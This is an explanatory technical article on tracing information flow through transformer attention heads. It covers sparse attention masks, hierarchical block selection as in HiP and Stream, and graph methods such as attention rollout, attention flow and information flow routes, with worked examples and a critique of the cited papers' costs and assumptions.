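# Using sparse attention patterns to trace information flow between attention heads

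## What does an attention map show?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer's attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. For any given text, each head produces an attention map, a table of weights that records how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network's internal parts produce its output, use these maps as evidence about where information travels. However, the size of a map grows with the square of the text's length. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) gives the size of a single map for 100,000 tokens as 20 gigabytes, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 272 heads, each with its own map.

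One way to trace information flow between attention heads is to use sparse attention patterns. The researcher deletes most of the entries in every attention map, checks that the model still gives the same output, and treats the remaining entries as candidate routes for the information behind that output. How much the trace can establish depends on what an entry means and what it leaves out.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

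A model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research runs, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small. Each layer has two parts. The attention module consists of several heads working in parallel (again 12), and it moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector h that it receives; each computes an update and adds it:

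after attention: h′ = h + Attn(h)

after the MLP: h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls these two lines over all the layers, so that the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by another matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The equations omit layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each part. For a fixed input, most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, so the additive picture is a good approximation.

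*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers share and that does no processing itself. Information stays in the stream until a later component cancels it by writing its negative. A head in GPT-2 small works with 64 dimensions out of the stream's 768, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact.

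### One head, step by step

At every position, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To compute one row of its map, the head takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at each position (multiplying entry by entry, then adding up), which gives one score per key. A causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, because the model has to predict text without access to what follows. The head then divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in the query and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The resulting weights form the row and add up to one.

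In an invented example, a head's vectors have four entries, so the divisor is 2, and the text is "The cat sat down". The query at "sat" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Key position | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| cat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| sat | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| down | (3, 0, 1, 1) | 8, masked | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

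With the mask, the row has three usable keys, and "cat" gets two thirds of the weight. "Down" would have taken more than four fifths of the weight if the mask had not been applied.

The head then mixes the value vectors in these proportions. If the values at the three positions are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), the mixture is (0.24, 0.67, 0.09, 0). A fourth learned matrix, the output projection, expands the mixture to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at "sat". The attention map is the matrix of these proportions for all tokens, with one row per token.

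### Where a head reads and what it moves

The steps above fall into two calculations that share no weights. The query and key matrices determine the map, which shows where the head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all the maps, then runs again with those maps held constant. In an attention-only model, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in computing the maps.

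Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors in one-layer models caused by this split between where a head attends and what it adds to the prediction. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The attention map sets how much "in" or "at" attends to "keep", but what the head then adds to the prediction depends on "keep" alone. The head therefore raises both "mind" and "bay" in both cases, so it also promotes the wrong phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

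An attention map shows only the first of the two calculations. A weight of 0.67 on "cat" doesn't show whether the head carried over the word's identity, its grammatical number or its position in the sentence. If the value vector at "cat" is close to zero, the head carried over almost nothing.

### How heads pass information to one another

An earlier attention head influences a later one only by writing to a subspace of the residual stream that the later head reads, or through an MLP between them. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three cases by which of the later head's matrices reads the earlier head's output, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) defines them concisely. In query composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query at a position and changes what that position attends to. In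 key composition, it enters the key and changes how a position matches incoming queries. In value composition, it enters the value and changes the content that the later head moves.

In the indirect object identification task, a model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Talking Heads* (2024) describes two of the connections that GPT-2 small uses for this task. The first is value composition. Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) attends from a repeated name back to its first occurrence, and its output feeds the values of head 7.9, an "inhibition" head. The second is query composition. Inhibition heads write into the queries of "mover" heads such as 9.9, which promote whatever token they attend to, and this steers the mover heads away from the repeated name.

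Value composition is the simplest kind to handle. If two heads in sequence each read from one position back, together they deliver information from two positions back, and the product of their attention maps gives the map of the pair. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Query and key composition cannot be described by such a product, because the earlier head changes the later head's map.

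Heads can also cooperate without composing. Adhikari trained a one-layer model with two heads on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, with six names and 60 possible sequences. The model reached perfect accuracy. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names' directions and the other wrote roughly their difference, so adding the two outputs largely cancelled the wrong name. Both heads attended to names, but neither used the other's output. When Adhikari trained a model with two layers and one head in each, the second head used the first head's output, mainly through queries and keys.

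### The induction pair

The best-understood case of composition is a pair of heads that continues a repeated phrase. If a text mentions "Mary Smith" once and much later comes to "Mary" again, the pair predicts "Smith". *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a paper on a synthetic benchmark, still treats this pair as the standard example.

In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Smith" attends one position back and writes information about "Mary" into the residual stream at "Smith". In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the second "Mary". In a step called key composition, its key matrix reads the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at "Smith" describes "Mary" rather than "Smith". The query matches this key, so most of the attention from the second "Mary" goes to "Smith". The head's value-output part then copies "Smith" and raises its logit. *In-context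 Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes information about the attended token itself as "quite irrelevant" to where an induction head attends.

The evidence for this account is good in small models. The heads behave the same way on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics can't help. Ordinary one-layer models never develop induction heads, as expected if an earlier layer must first write information for the induction head to read. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that a single layer could shift the key information by itself, and the altered one-layer models showed the same abrupt improvement during training as deeper models. For large models with MLPs, their evidence on how much induction heads contribute is mostly correlational.

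### What a link leaves out

In the induction head's map, the decisive link runs from the second "Mary" to "Smith". The map doesn't show that this link depends on the first "Mary" and the previous-token head. A reader with only this map would probably conclude, wrongly, that "Smith" drew attention because of its own content. The previous-token head's map shows every token attending to the one before it, but it doesn't show that a later head depends on the result.

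A second mechanism can produce the same link in the induction head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of it in GPT-2, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both mechanisms. In the second, the earlier head is a duplicate-token head, which attends from the second "Mary" to the first and copies the first one's position into the stream at the second. The induction head's query shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to "Smith". This is query composition. It uses a different earlier head from the first mechanism, and that head writes at a different place in the text.

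Checking which earlier heads wrote something that the later head can read does not identify the missing head, because too many of them did. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has 108 heads in the layers before it, and Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, report that most upstream heads write at least some component into the query or key subspace of any given later head. Even in a two-layer model, the list of contributors is easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues first reported that their induction heads composed with a single earlier head, but after fixing a software bug they found that two of the induction heads also relied on another, which attends to the last several tokens.

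It is just as hard to tell from an attention map what information a head moves. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second family of induction heads that copy whole words or concepts and attend to the ends of multi-token words. When they disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have reproduced verbatim. A link that looks like token copying may therefore carry a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens.

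### Three meanings of "sparse"

The word "sparse" turns up in this literature for three different things, and paper titles do not always make clear which.

In sparse attention, each query attends to only a few keys. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025), a large comparison of sparse attention methods, describes them as approximating dense attention with a subset of the query-key interactions. Engineers developed them mainly to reduce the compute needed to process long texts. The restriction can be imposed on a finished model or trained in. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes the second approach and reports a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with about 0.4% of its attention links active and a loss comparable to the dense version's. Tracing by pruned links uses "sparse" to mean few keys per query.

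In Franco and Crovella's title, "sparse attention" means that a head's attention score depends on few directions in its query-key matrix. In GPT-2 small, the score between two tokens is a sum of 64 terms, one for each pair of directions that the matrix compares. They found that typically 20 or fewer of these terms, often just two or three, account for the score. A head that is sparse in this sense may still spread its attention over many keys.

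Weight sparsity means that many of the model's parameters are zero, and these zeros are the same for every text, whereas the pattern of attention links changes with each input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights at zero, in which the smallest set of components sufficient for a simple task was roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models of comparable quality. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually.

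### The central idea

In the invented row above, suppose we delete the link to "sat", which had the smallest weight. The two remaining keys held 91% of the original weight, and the softmax rescales them to 0.27 and 0.73. The head's output changes a little. If the model's prediction stays the same, it didn't depend on the deleted link. Rosser and colleagues apply this test to all heads at once and to blocks of neighbouring tokens, often 32 tokens each. For each block of queries, they keep only the k key blocks with the highest scores, and they search for the smallest k at which the model still produces the same next two tokens. Then they read the remaining links. In their experiments, this removed 97–99% of links in long reasoning traces and 90–96% when the task was to retrieve a planted fact.

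The procedure only partly tests the hypothesis that the kept links mark the route of the information. A successful run shows that these links are enough to produce two tokens of output when the model's MLPs and residual connections are left intact. It does not show that each link was necessary, since every head must keep k blocks per query block whether or not that head matters to the answer. In the Mary Smith text, a good trace would keep the induction head's link from the second "Mary" back to "Smith". The previous-token head's link from "Smith" to the first "Mary" would usually fall inside a single 32-token block, so the mask would show only that block attending to itself. The masks would not show that the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

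## How are the few key blocks chosen?

Rosser and colleagues report that Gemma 3 4B's attention maps for a text of 100,000 tokens total 3.84 TB. This looks like an arithmetic slip, because they also say the model has 34 layers with 8 heads each, and 272 maps of 20 GB (10 billion entries at two bytes each) total 5.44 TB. Either way, the maps would not fit on an A100, a common data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory.

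A model can run without storing its attention maps. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing exact attention on a GPU, works through each map in small tiles and discards each tile after use, so memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But the number of query-key dot products still grows with the square of the length, and no map is left to read afterward. To trace links through a long text, a researcher has to find the large entries of each map without storing the whole map, and preferably without computing most of it.

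### Exact selection

In exact top-k selection, a head computes every score as usual, keeps the k highest scores in each row and sets the rest to minus infinity before the softmax. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *HiP Attention*, write this as

M = top_k_mask(QKᵀ)

P̂ = softmax(mask_M(QKᵀ))

Ô = P̂V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and M has a one for every link that survives. Lee and colleagues wanted trained models to run faster on long texts. Rosser and colleagues took over the method because they wanted to read M, the sparse mask.

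Both groups work with blocks of tokens. A key block's score for a query block is the largest dot product between any key in the key block and any query in the query block. With 32 tokens per block, that is the maximum of 1,024 dot products. Lee and colleagues introduced blocks because GPUs multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size. The block size also sets the resolution of tracing, and Rosser and colleagues suggest 32 tokens for links between sentences and 128 for links between paragraphs.

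Ranking blocks by their maximum score means that a single pair of tokens can get a whole block selected. It also compares scores across queries, even though they are not comparable, because the softmax works on one query at a time and ignores any constant added to all of that query's scores. Suppose one query in a block scores between 20 and 21 with every key, while another scores 15 with one key and 0 with the rest. The second query puts nearly all its weight on that one key, but the first query's scores determine which blocks are kept.

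### The hierarchical search

Exact selection still needs every dot product. Hierarchically Pruned Attention, or HiP, the method of Lee and colleagues, avoids many of them by scoring only one block from each stretch of text. For each query block, the search has five steps:

1. Divide the key blocks into k runs of equal length.
2. Cut each run in half, which gives 2k branches.
3. Score one representative block from each branch against the query block.
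4. Keep the k branches with the highest scores and discard the others.
5. Return to step 2 until every branch is a single block.

Each round halves the branches, so 12 rounds are enough for the 3,125 blocks in a text of 100,000 tokens. In the 2024 version, the first block represents its branch. *A Training-Free Sub-Quadratic Cost Transformer Model Serving Framework with Hierarchically Pruned Attention* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the key at the centre instead.

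Stream, Rosser and colleagues' algorithm, follows the 2024 version and adds rules for causal masks and for texts of any length. It pads the text with dummy tokens until the length is a multiple of both block sizes, and it forbids all links to or from the dummies. A key block is valid for a query block if the causal mask allows at least one pair of tokens between them. A branch with no valid block gets a score of minus infinity. Otherwise, the first valid block represents the branch, and the score is the maximum over permitted pairs only. This last rule matters when a query block is scored against itself, since almost half of those pairs would have a token attending to a later one.

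When a query block near the start of the text has k or fewer valid key blocks, Stream keeps all of them. Otherwise, it selects k key blocks by score alone and does not automatically include any, even the one containing the query block's own tokens.

### When the representative misleads

Suppose eight key blocks score 3, 1, 2, 9, 4, 0, 1 and 5 against a query block, and k is 2. Exact selection keeps the fourth block (9) and the eighth (5). The hierarchical search starts with two groups of four consecutive blocks and splits each group in half.

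| Round | Branches | Score of each first block | Branches kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 1–2, 5–6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 1, 5 |

The search selects blocks 1 and 5. It never computes block 4's score of 9, because block 3, which scores 2, represents both blocks in the first round. The search computes eight scores in total, as many as exact selection would need here, but it scores blocks 1 and 5 twice and never scores blocks 4 and 8.

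The chosen blocks can miss nearly all of a query's attention weight. Retained mass is the share of a query's full attention weight that falls on the kept keys. If each block held a single key and these were the scaled scores, the two chosen blocks would have a retained mass of under 1%, compared with 99% for the best two.

Such misses are rarer if neighbouring keys have similar scores, because any block in a branch then roughly represents the rest. Lee and colleagues call this attention locality. They tested it on a sample of natural text by comparing the scores of keys at various distances from each other, using one head in layer 17 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The differences were roughly normally distributed with a mean near zero, and their spread grew with distance. A jump from 2 to 9 between neighbours, as in the example, would therefore be unusual. But this evidence comes from one head out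 of hundreds, and a head that attends to one particular name or number may well have sharper peaks.

Lee and colleagues also prove a result for the simplest case, where k is 1 and the search splits the keys into two halves. Under the locality assumption, the half whose centre key scores higher is more likely to contain the best key. They argue by intuition that this extends to repeated rounds, and conclude that the search beats random selection on average. Beating random selection is a weak standard for a map meant to show where information came from.

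The theorem also depends on using the centre as the representative, because every key is at least as close to the centre of its own half as to the centre of the other half. If the first block is the representative instead, a key near the end of one branch is closer to the start of the next branch than to the start of its own, so under locality it tends to raise the score of the wrong branch. In the example, the block that scores 9 is next to the fifth block, which wins its round with a score of 4. Stream uses the first valid block, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the blocks it misses are probably mostly late in a branch.

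Retrieval accuracy can fall as the context grows if the number of selected keys stays fixed. Lee and colleagues hid a five-digit passkey in repetitive filler text and asked Llama 3.1 8B to return it, with HiP keeping about 1,000 keys per query at every length. Accuracy was 100% at 32,000 tokens, 68% at 64,000 and 33% at 128,000, while full attention scored 100% at all three lengths. The comparison didn't include exact top-k selection with the same budget, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from HiP's search missing important keys and how much from keeping too few.

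### What the search costs

With 100,000 tokens, blocks of 32 and k = 6, there are 3,125 query blocks. In each of 12 rounds, the search compares each query block with 12 branches, at 1,024 dot products per branch:

3,125 × 12 × 12 × 1,024 ≈ 460 million dot products per head

Full causal attention needs about 5 billion query-key comparisons, and the search needs roughly an eleventh as many. The search's true count is slightly lower because Stream skips branches that lie entirely in the future. Attention over the chosen blocks adds only 19 million comparisons, since each query reads 192 keys.

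The saving is therefore much smaller than one would expect from the sparsity. For every link it keeps, the search computes 24 dot products, two in each round. It computes fewer than full attention only if the mask keeps less than about 4% of the causal links, which at this length means a k below 65. At 20,000 tokens, the search takes 10 rounds and the limit is 5%. Rosser and colleagues' retrieval masks kept 4–10% of links at lengths up to 20,000 tokens, so in many of those runs the search probably saved little or no arithmetic. At 1,000 tokens and k = 6, the search computes about 2 million dot products, compared with half a million for full attention.

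Stream clearly saves memory because it can store a mask as a list of k block numbers for each query block. At 100,000 tokens and k = 6, each head needs 18,750 numbers. At four bytes per number, 272 heads take about 20 MB instead of 5.44 TB.

Rosser and colleagues report masks 28,000 to 68,000 times smaller than the dense maps for reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. Recording one entry per pair of 32-token blocks accounts for a factor of 1,024, if each entry takes the same space, and pruning accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 27 to 66.

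Their GPU memory measurements fit a straight line well, with a mean R² (the share of variation that a fitted curve explains) of 0.93. Running time fits the predicted T log T curve less well, with a mean R² of 0.73, so it may grow at a different rate. They also report that one pass with Stream takes less time than two ordinary passes, and that their code, which they have not optimised for specific hardware, runs slower than they would like.

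HiP has faster code. On a 32,000-token prompt in LLaMA2-7B, Lee and colleagues found that attention took 19 milliseconds with HiP, using 512 keys per query, and 57 with FlashAttention. In a single layer of another model generating text at the same length, attention took 4.1 milliseconds with a standard implementation, 1.7 with HiP, and 0.46 when HiP reused a mask from an earlier step. Finding the blocks thus took nearly three quarters of HiP's time, which agrees with the count above.

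### The dense early layers

In their main tests, both groups leave the early layers dense because heads there tend to spread their attention over many keys, so a small k would discard much of the attention weight. Lee and colleagues left the bottom three or four layers dense in their 2024 language-modelling tests, and Rosser and colleagues leave the first three dense.

Rosser and colleagues checked this choice in an ablation, a test that varies one part of a method at a time. They plotted the best k against layer depth, along with the perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a text) at that k. They concluded that attention in the first three layers is less sparse and that pruning there degrades performance.

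In Gemma 3 4B, three dense layers contain 24 of the 272 heads. Each of those heads still computes 5 billion dot products at 100,000 tokens, so the model's total running time still has a quadratic term. Storing the full attention maps for all 24 heads would take 480 GB. In practice, a sparse trace starts at the fourth layer, so it may miss information that moved between positions in earlier layers. This is a problem for tracing induction because previous-token heads, the first half of the induction pair, sit in early layers.

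Mistakes can also carry over from one pruned layer to the next. Stream computes and applies its masks in the same pass, so if it misses a block in the fourth layer, the fifth layer forms its queries and keys from an altered residual stream.

### Finding the smallest k

The right k depends on the text and the task, and isn't known in advance. Rosser and colleagues therefore compare a run that uses full attention (the dense run) to several that use sparse masks (pruned runs), and accept a k if the next two tokens match. This match is a practical stand-in for unchanged performance. Because the same k applies to all pruned heads and positions, it can keep more blocks than one head needs and too few for another, and it prunes late query blocks the most.

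A binary search between 1 and the number of key blocks finds k. It tries the middle value, moves to the lower half if the tokens match and to the upper half if they don't, and repeats until one value is left.

Rosser and colleagues say the method needs one forward pass when k is known and ⌊log₂ k⌋ passes otherwise. For a new text, k isn't known in advance, so the single pass doesn't apply. At 100,000 tokens, k has 3,125 possible values, and finding the right one takes up to 12 yes-or-no trials. If the right k is 6, the formula gives two passes, but two trials can distinguish at most four values. The formula is about right only if k means the largest possible value, which gives 11 passes.

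Each trial also has to generate two tokens. The first requires a pass over the whole text, and the second requires a short extra step if the keys and values are still in memory. Including the dense run, the total is about 13 passes over the text and 13 short steps, although a trial can stop early if its first token is wrong. The early trials take the most compute because a binary search over 3,125 values begins near k = 1,563, where hierarchical selection saves no compute over full attention.

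Binary search assumes that if one k works, every larger k works too. Rosser and colleagues found this typically held. Once two tokens matched, the model usually reproduced the entire output at any higher k.

A harder problem is interpreting the smallest k. In the eight-block example, suppose the output depends only on the fourth block, which scores 9. Exact selection finds it at k = 1. The hierarchical search returns the fifth block at k = 1 and the first and fifth at k = 2. It finds the fourth only at k = 3, where the initial runs start in different places, and still returns the first and fifth. The reported minimum would be 3, although two of the three selected blocks would be irrelevant to the output. A large k can therefore mean that the output depends on several blocks, or that the search missed the right one at smaller values.

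### Other ways to choose

*The Sparse Frontier* counts more than 150 papers with "sparse attention" in their titles between January 2025 and January 2026. It tests training-free methods at up to 95% sparsity, below the 97–99% in Stream's reasoning traces. Some of the newer papers measure selection errors directly, which is relevant to tracing.

Many selectors summarise a block by the average of its keys. A query's dot product with that average equals the average of its dot products with the individual keys. If each block in the example held a single key, the four pairs would score 2, 5.5, 2 and 3, and the search would find both of the best blocks. Averaging fails on other inputs. If the key scoring 9 were paired with one scoring −8, the pair would average 0.5 and the search would drop it.

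Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity*, build a pyramid of such averages and search it from the top down. To score a block, they raise e to the power of each score in it, add up the results and take the logarithm. This tracks the total attention weight on the block, whereas Stream tracks the highest single score. If one block has 32 keys that all score 2, and another has one key that scores 5 and others that add almost nothing, the sums before taking the logarithm are 236 and 148. Tang and colleagues' method would therefore rank the first block higher, while Stream would rank the second higher.

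They measure selection errors against the K blocks that receive the most weight under full attention. They report the share of those blocks that a selector finds, and the weight on the selector's blocks divided by the weight on the best K. On 100 prompts with K = 8, their method scored highest on average on both measures among the selectors they compared. The first measure counts some blocks that every selector had to keep, which raises all the scores. Better selection did not eliminate the loss of accuracy, at least in models trained with the method. Their largest model found a single planted fact 71% of the time at 16,000 tokens, compared with 99% for a model trained with full attention.

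Their timings also suggest that a hierarchy saves time only on long texts. Scoring every block average was faster up to 16,000 tokens, but the pyramid was about ten times faster at 256,000. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (2026) reports a similar threshold for a different method. Its sparse attention became as fast as full attention at about 16,000 tokens and processed a 512,000-token prompt 13.5 times faster.

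That method learns which chunks to select while the model trains on ordinary text. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* attributes the gap between earlier chunk-based methods and full attention to inaccurate chunk selection. In *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026) add a tree-shaped selector to an already trained model and train it for a billion tokens to match the original model's outputs. Selectors of this kind may well miss fewer important chunks, but a researcher who uses one is tracing information flow in a modified model.

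*Attend at the Right Resolution* (Raza, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) varies the block size from head to head without changing the model's weights. The method starts with regions of eight tokens and merges neighbouring regions whose keys point in similar directions, counting only the directions to which the head responds strongly. A single block size doesn't suit every head. In a comparison of two heads at a fixed block size of 128, the selection captured 95% of one head's attention weight and 59% of the other's. Stream uses one block size for all heads, so its masks may be much more faithful for some heads than for others.

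With the same number of keys per query, Raza and colleagues report a retained mass of 88.1% for their method, 87.5% and 85.3% for two earlier selectors, and 80.7% for a version of their method that uses the same resolution in every head. On a set of retrieval and question-answering tasks where each query could read 1,024 keys, accuracy was 92.2% with their method, 91.2% with the fixed-resolution version, and 93.2% with full attention. The fixed-resolution version retained 7.4 points less attention weight than their method but was only one point less accurate. A model can evidently give the right answer even when the selector leaves out links that carried a substantial share of the original attention.

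## How are the kept blocks joined into routes through the layers?

A sparse mask covers only one head in one layer, but information from an early passage may need several heads in successive layers to reach the end of the text. To find that route, a researcher stacks the masks in layer order and treats them as one graph.

### From masks to a graph

Each node in the graph is one block of text at one depth. The bottom row holds the blocks as they enter the first layer, and each layer adds a row above. If any head in a layer kept the link from a query block to a key block, an edge runs from the key block in the row below to the query block in the row above. A residual edge joins every block to itself in the next row, because the residual stream carries a block's vectors upward whether or not any head attends to them. All heads in a layer read the same incoming stream, so a route can use at most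 one attention link per layer.

Routes run upward through the layers and forward through the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer can pass information from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text it writes. So each newly written token enters the graph at the bottom row.

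In an invented example, a text has four blocks and the model has three layers with one head each. Block 1 states a fact, and block 4 ends with a question about it. Pruning leaves five links between different blocks, and each query block puts the rest of its attention weight on itself.

| Layer | Query block | Key block | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
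| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

The routes can be traced by starting at block 4 in the top row and working down. In layer 3, block 4 reads block 3, which read block 2 in layer 2, which read block 1 in layer 1. This is a relayed route from the fact to the answer. The residual edge gives a second route, in which block 4 read block 1 directly in layer 2 and kept the result through layer 3. The last link in the table has the largest weight, but it isn't part of any route to the answer because no later layer reads what it delivered to block 3.

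The masks alone give no reason to prefer the relayed route to the direct one. Real models have an enormous number of routes. Gemma 3 1B, the small Google model in Rosser and colleagues' retrieval study, has 26 layers. For a text of 32 blocks, its unpruned graph has about 103 billion routes from block 16 at the bottom to block 32 at the top, even counting parallel links in different heads as one.

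A block graph can also show routes that don't exist. Suppose one link delivers information to the fifth token of a block, and a link in the next layer reads only the twentieth token of the same block. Each token has its own residual stream, so nothing passes from the first link to the second, even though the graph connects them. A researcher can check for this by computing token-level attention for the few blocks on the route.

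### Rollout and flow

Methods for joining attention maps across layers are older than sparse tracing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two of them, attention rollout and attention flow. Both average the heads in each layer to get a single map W, and then replace it with

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term represents the residual connection. It assumes that half of what a position holds after each layer came from the position itself, and that attention supplied the other half.

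Attention rollout treats each weight in A as the proportion of information that passes along an edge. The strength of a route is the product of its weights, and the strengths of all routes from an input to the output add up. Matrix multiplication does both steps at once. For a model with L layers, the rollout is

R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

In the toy example, the relayed route has a strength of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.03, since the 0.5 halves each attention weight. The direct route has a strength of 1 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Block 1's rollout score is the sum of the two, 0.105.

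Attention flow treats the weights as edge capacities. A route can carry no more than its lowest-capacity edge allows, and routes that share an edge must share its capacity. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that could pass between an input and the output. The relayed route can carry 0.25 and the direct route 0.1. They share no edges, so block 1's flow score is their sum, 0.35.

| Input block | Rollout | Flow |
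| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 0.75 |

Rollout and flow give different results for which of the two routes is stronger and whether block 1 or block 3 contributed more. Rollout lowers a route's score with each additional step, so it favours short routes, while flow scores a route only by its weakest step.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both rollout and flow on a six-layer model they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the predicted probability of the correct class. At the top layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. At the third layer, the correlations were −0.11, 0.51 and 0.70, respectively. The results were much weaker on DistilBERT,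 a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. For that model, they compared the three methods with input gradients, another measure of a token's influence, and none of the correlations at the top layer exceeded 0.14.

Neither model had a causal mask. In a model that has one, every later position can read the first tokens, so both methods are biased toward the start of the text. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can read. *AtMan* (2023), which measures a token's importance by manipulating attention, adapted rollout to causal models. Rollout's mean average precision on a question-answering dataset was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's method. On images, rollout gave large spurious scores to the last two patches.

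*AtMan* also dismisses attention flow as too computationally demanding for large language models. Abnar and Zuidema say the computation it requires is proportional to d²n⁴, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. If each node is a block of 32 tokens, n⁴ shrinks by a factor of about a million, so attention flow may be practical on the block graph even where it is impractical on tokens.

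Rollout has remained in use mostly outside language. *GMAR* (2025) modifies it for vision transformers by using gradients to weight the heads. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still applies the original version to image classifiers, but notes that the result is the same whichever class the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that the "information flow" it reports is a property of the multiplied matrices and may differ from how the hidden states evolve.

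Averaging over heads is a particular problem for retrieval. Gemma 3 1B has four heads per layer, so if one head puts 90% of its weight on the planted fact and the others ignore it, the average is 0.225, and halving that for the residual connection leaves 0.11. An unweighted block graph avoids this dilution because one head is enough to create an edge, but it treats links that carried very little the same as strong ones.

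Rollout also multiplies attention maps, as in a virtual attention head, so it describes only value composition. In the Mary Smith example, it would count a route from the first "Mary" through "Smith" to the second "Mary" as if it had carried the word itself, although the first link mattered only for the key at "Smith".

### Weighting edges by what they add

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, replace attention weights with a measure of what each edge contributes. Their graph has two nodes per token in each layer, one after the attention module and one after the MLP. The vector at a node is the sum of the vectors that arrive along its edges:

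y = z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m

At the first of the two nodes, one z is the residual stream from below, and each of the others is what one head brings from one earlier position, meaning the attention weight times the value vector after the output projection. At the second, there are only two, the residual stream and the MLP's output. Ferrando and Voita define

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The importance of an edge is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all edges into the node.

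Suppose three edges contribute the vectors (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Their sum is (4, 2), which has a length of 6. The vectors are at distances 1, 4 and 7 from the sum, so their proximities are 5, 2 and 0, and their importances are 0.71, 0.29 and 0. A large attention weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero would also give an importance close to zero, whereas rollout would use the full weight. But the third edge has zero importance even though it cancels part of the first, so the measure probably undercounts heads that work by removing information.

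The algorithm starts at the final position in the top layer and keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03 or 0.04 in GPT-2 small. It repeats this at each node it reaches until it arrives at the input. This requires only one ordinary forward pass. Ferrando and Voita report that it took 5 seconds for 50 examples of the Mary-and-John task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, which repeatedly runs the model with altered activations.

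On that task, the routes contained most of the heads that earlier work had found by activation patching, in which researchers replace an internal activation with its value from a different prompt. They also contained several heads that are active in nearly every sentence, which dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. Some heads, including previous-token heads, mattered equally for both kinds of sentence, so comparing the two would miss them even though the model uses them.

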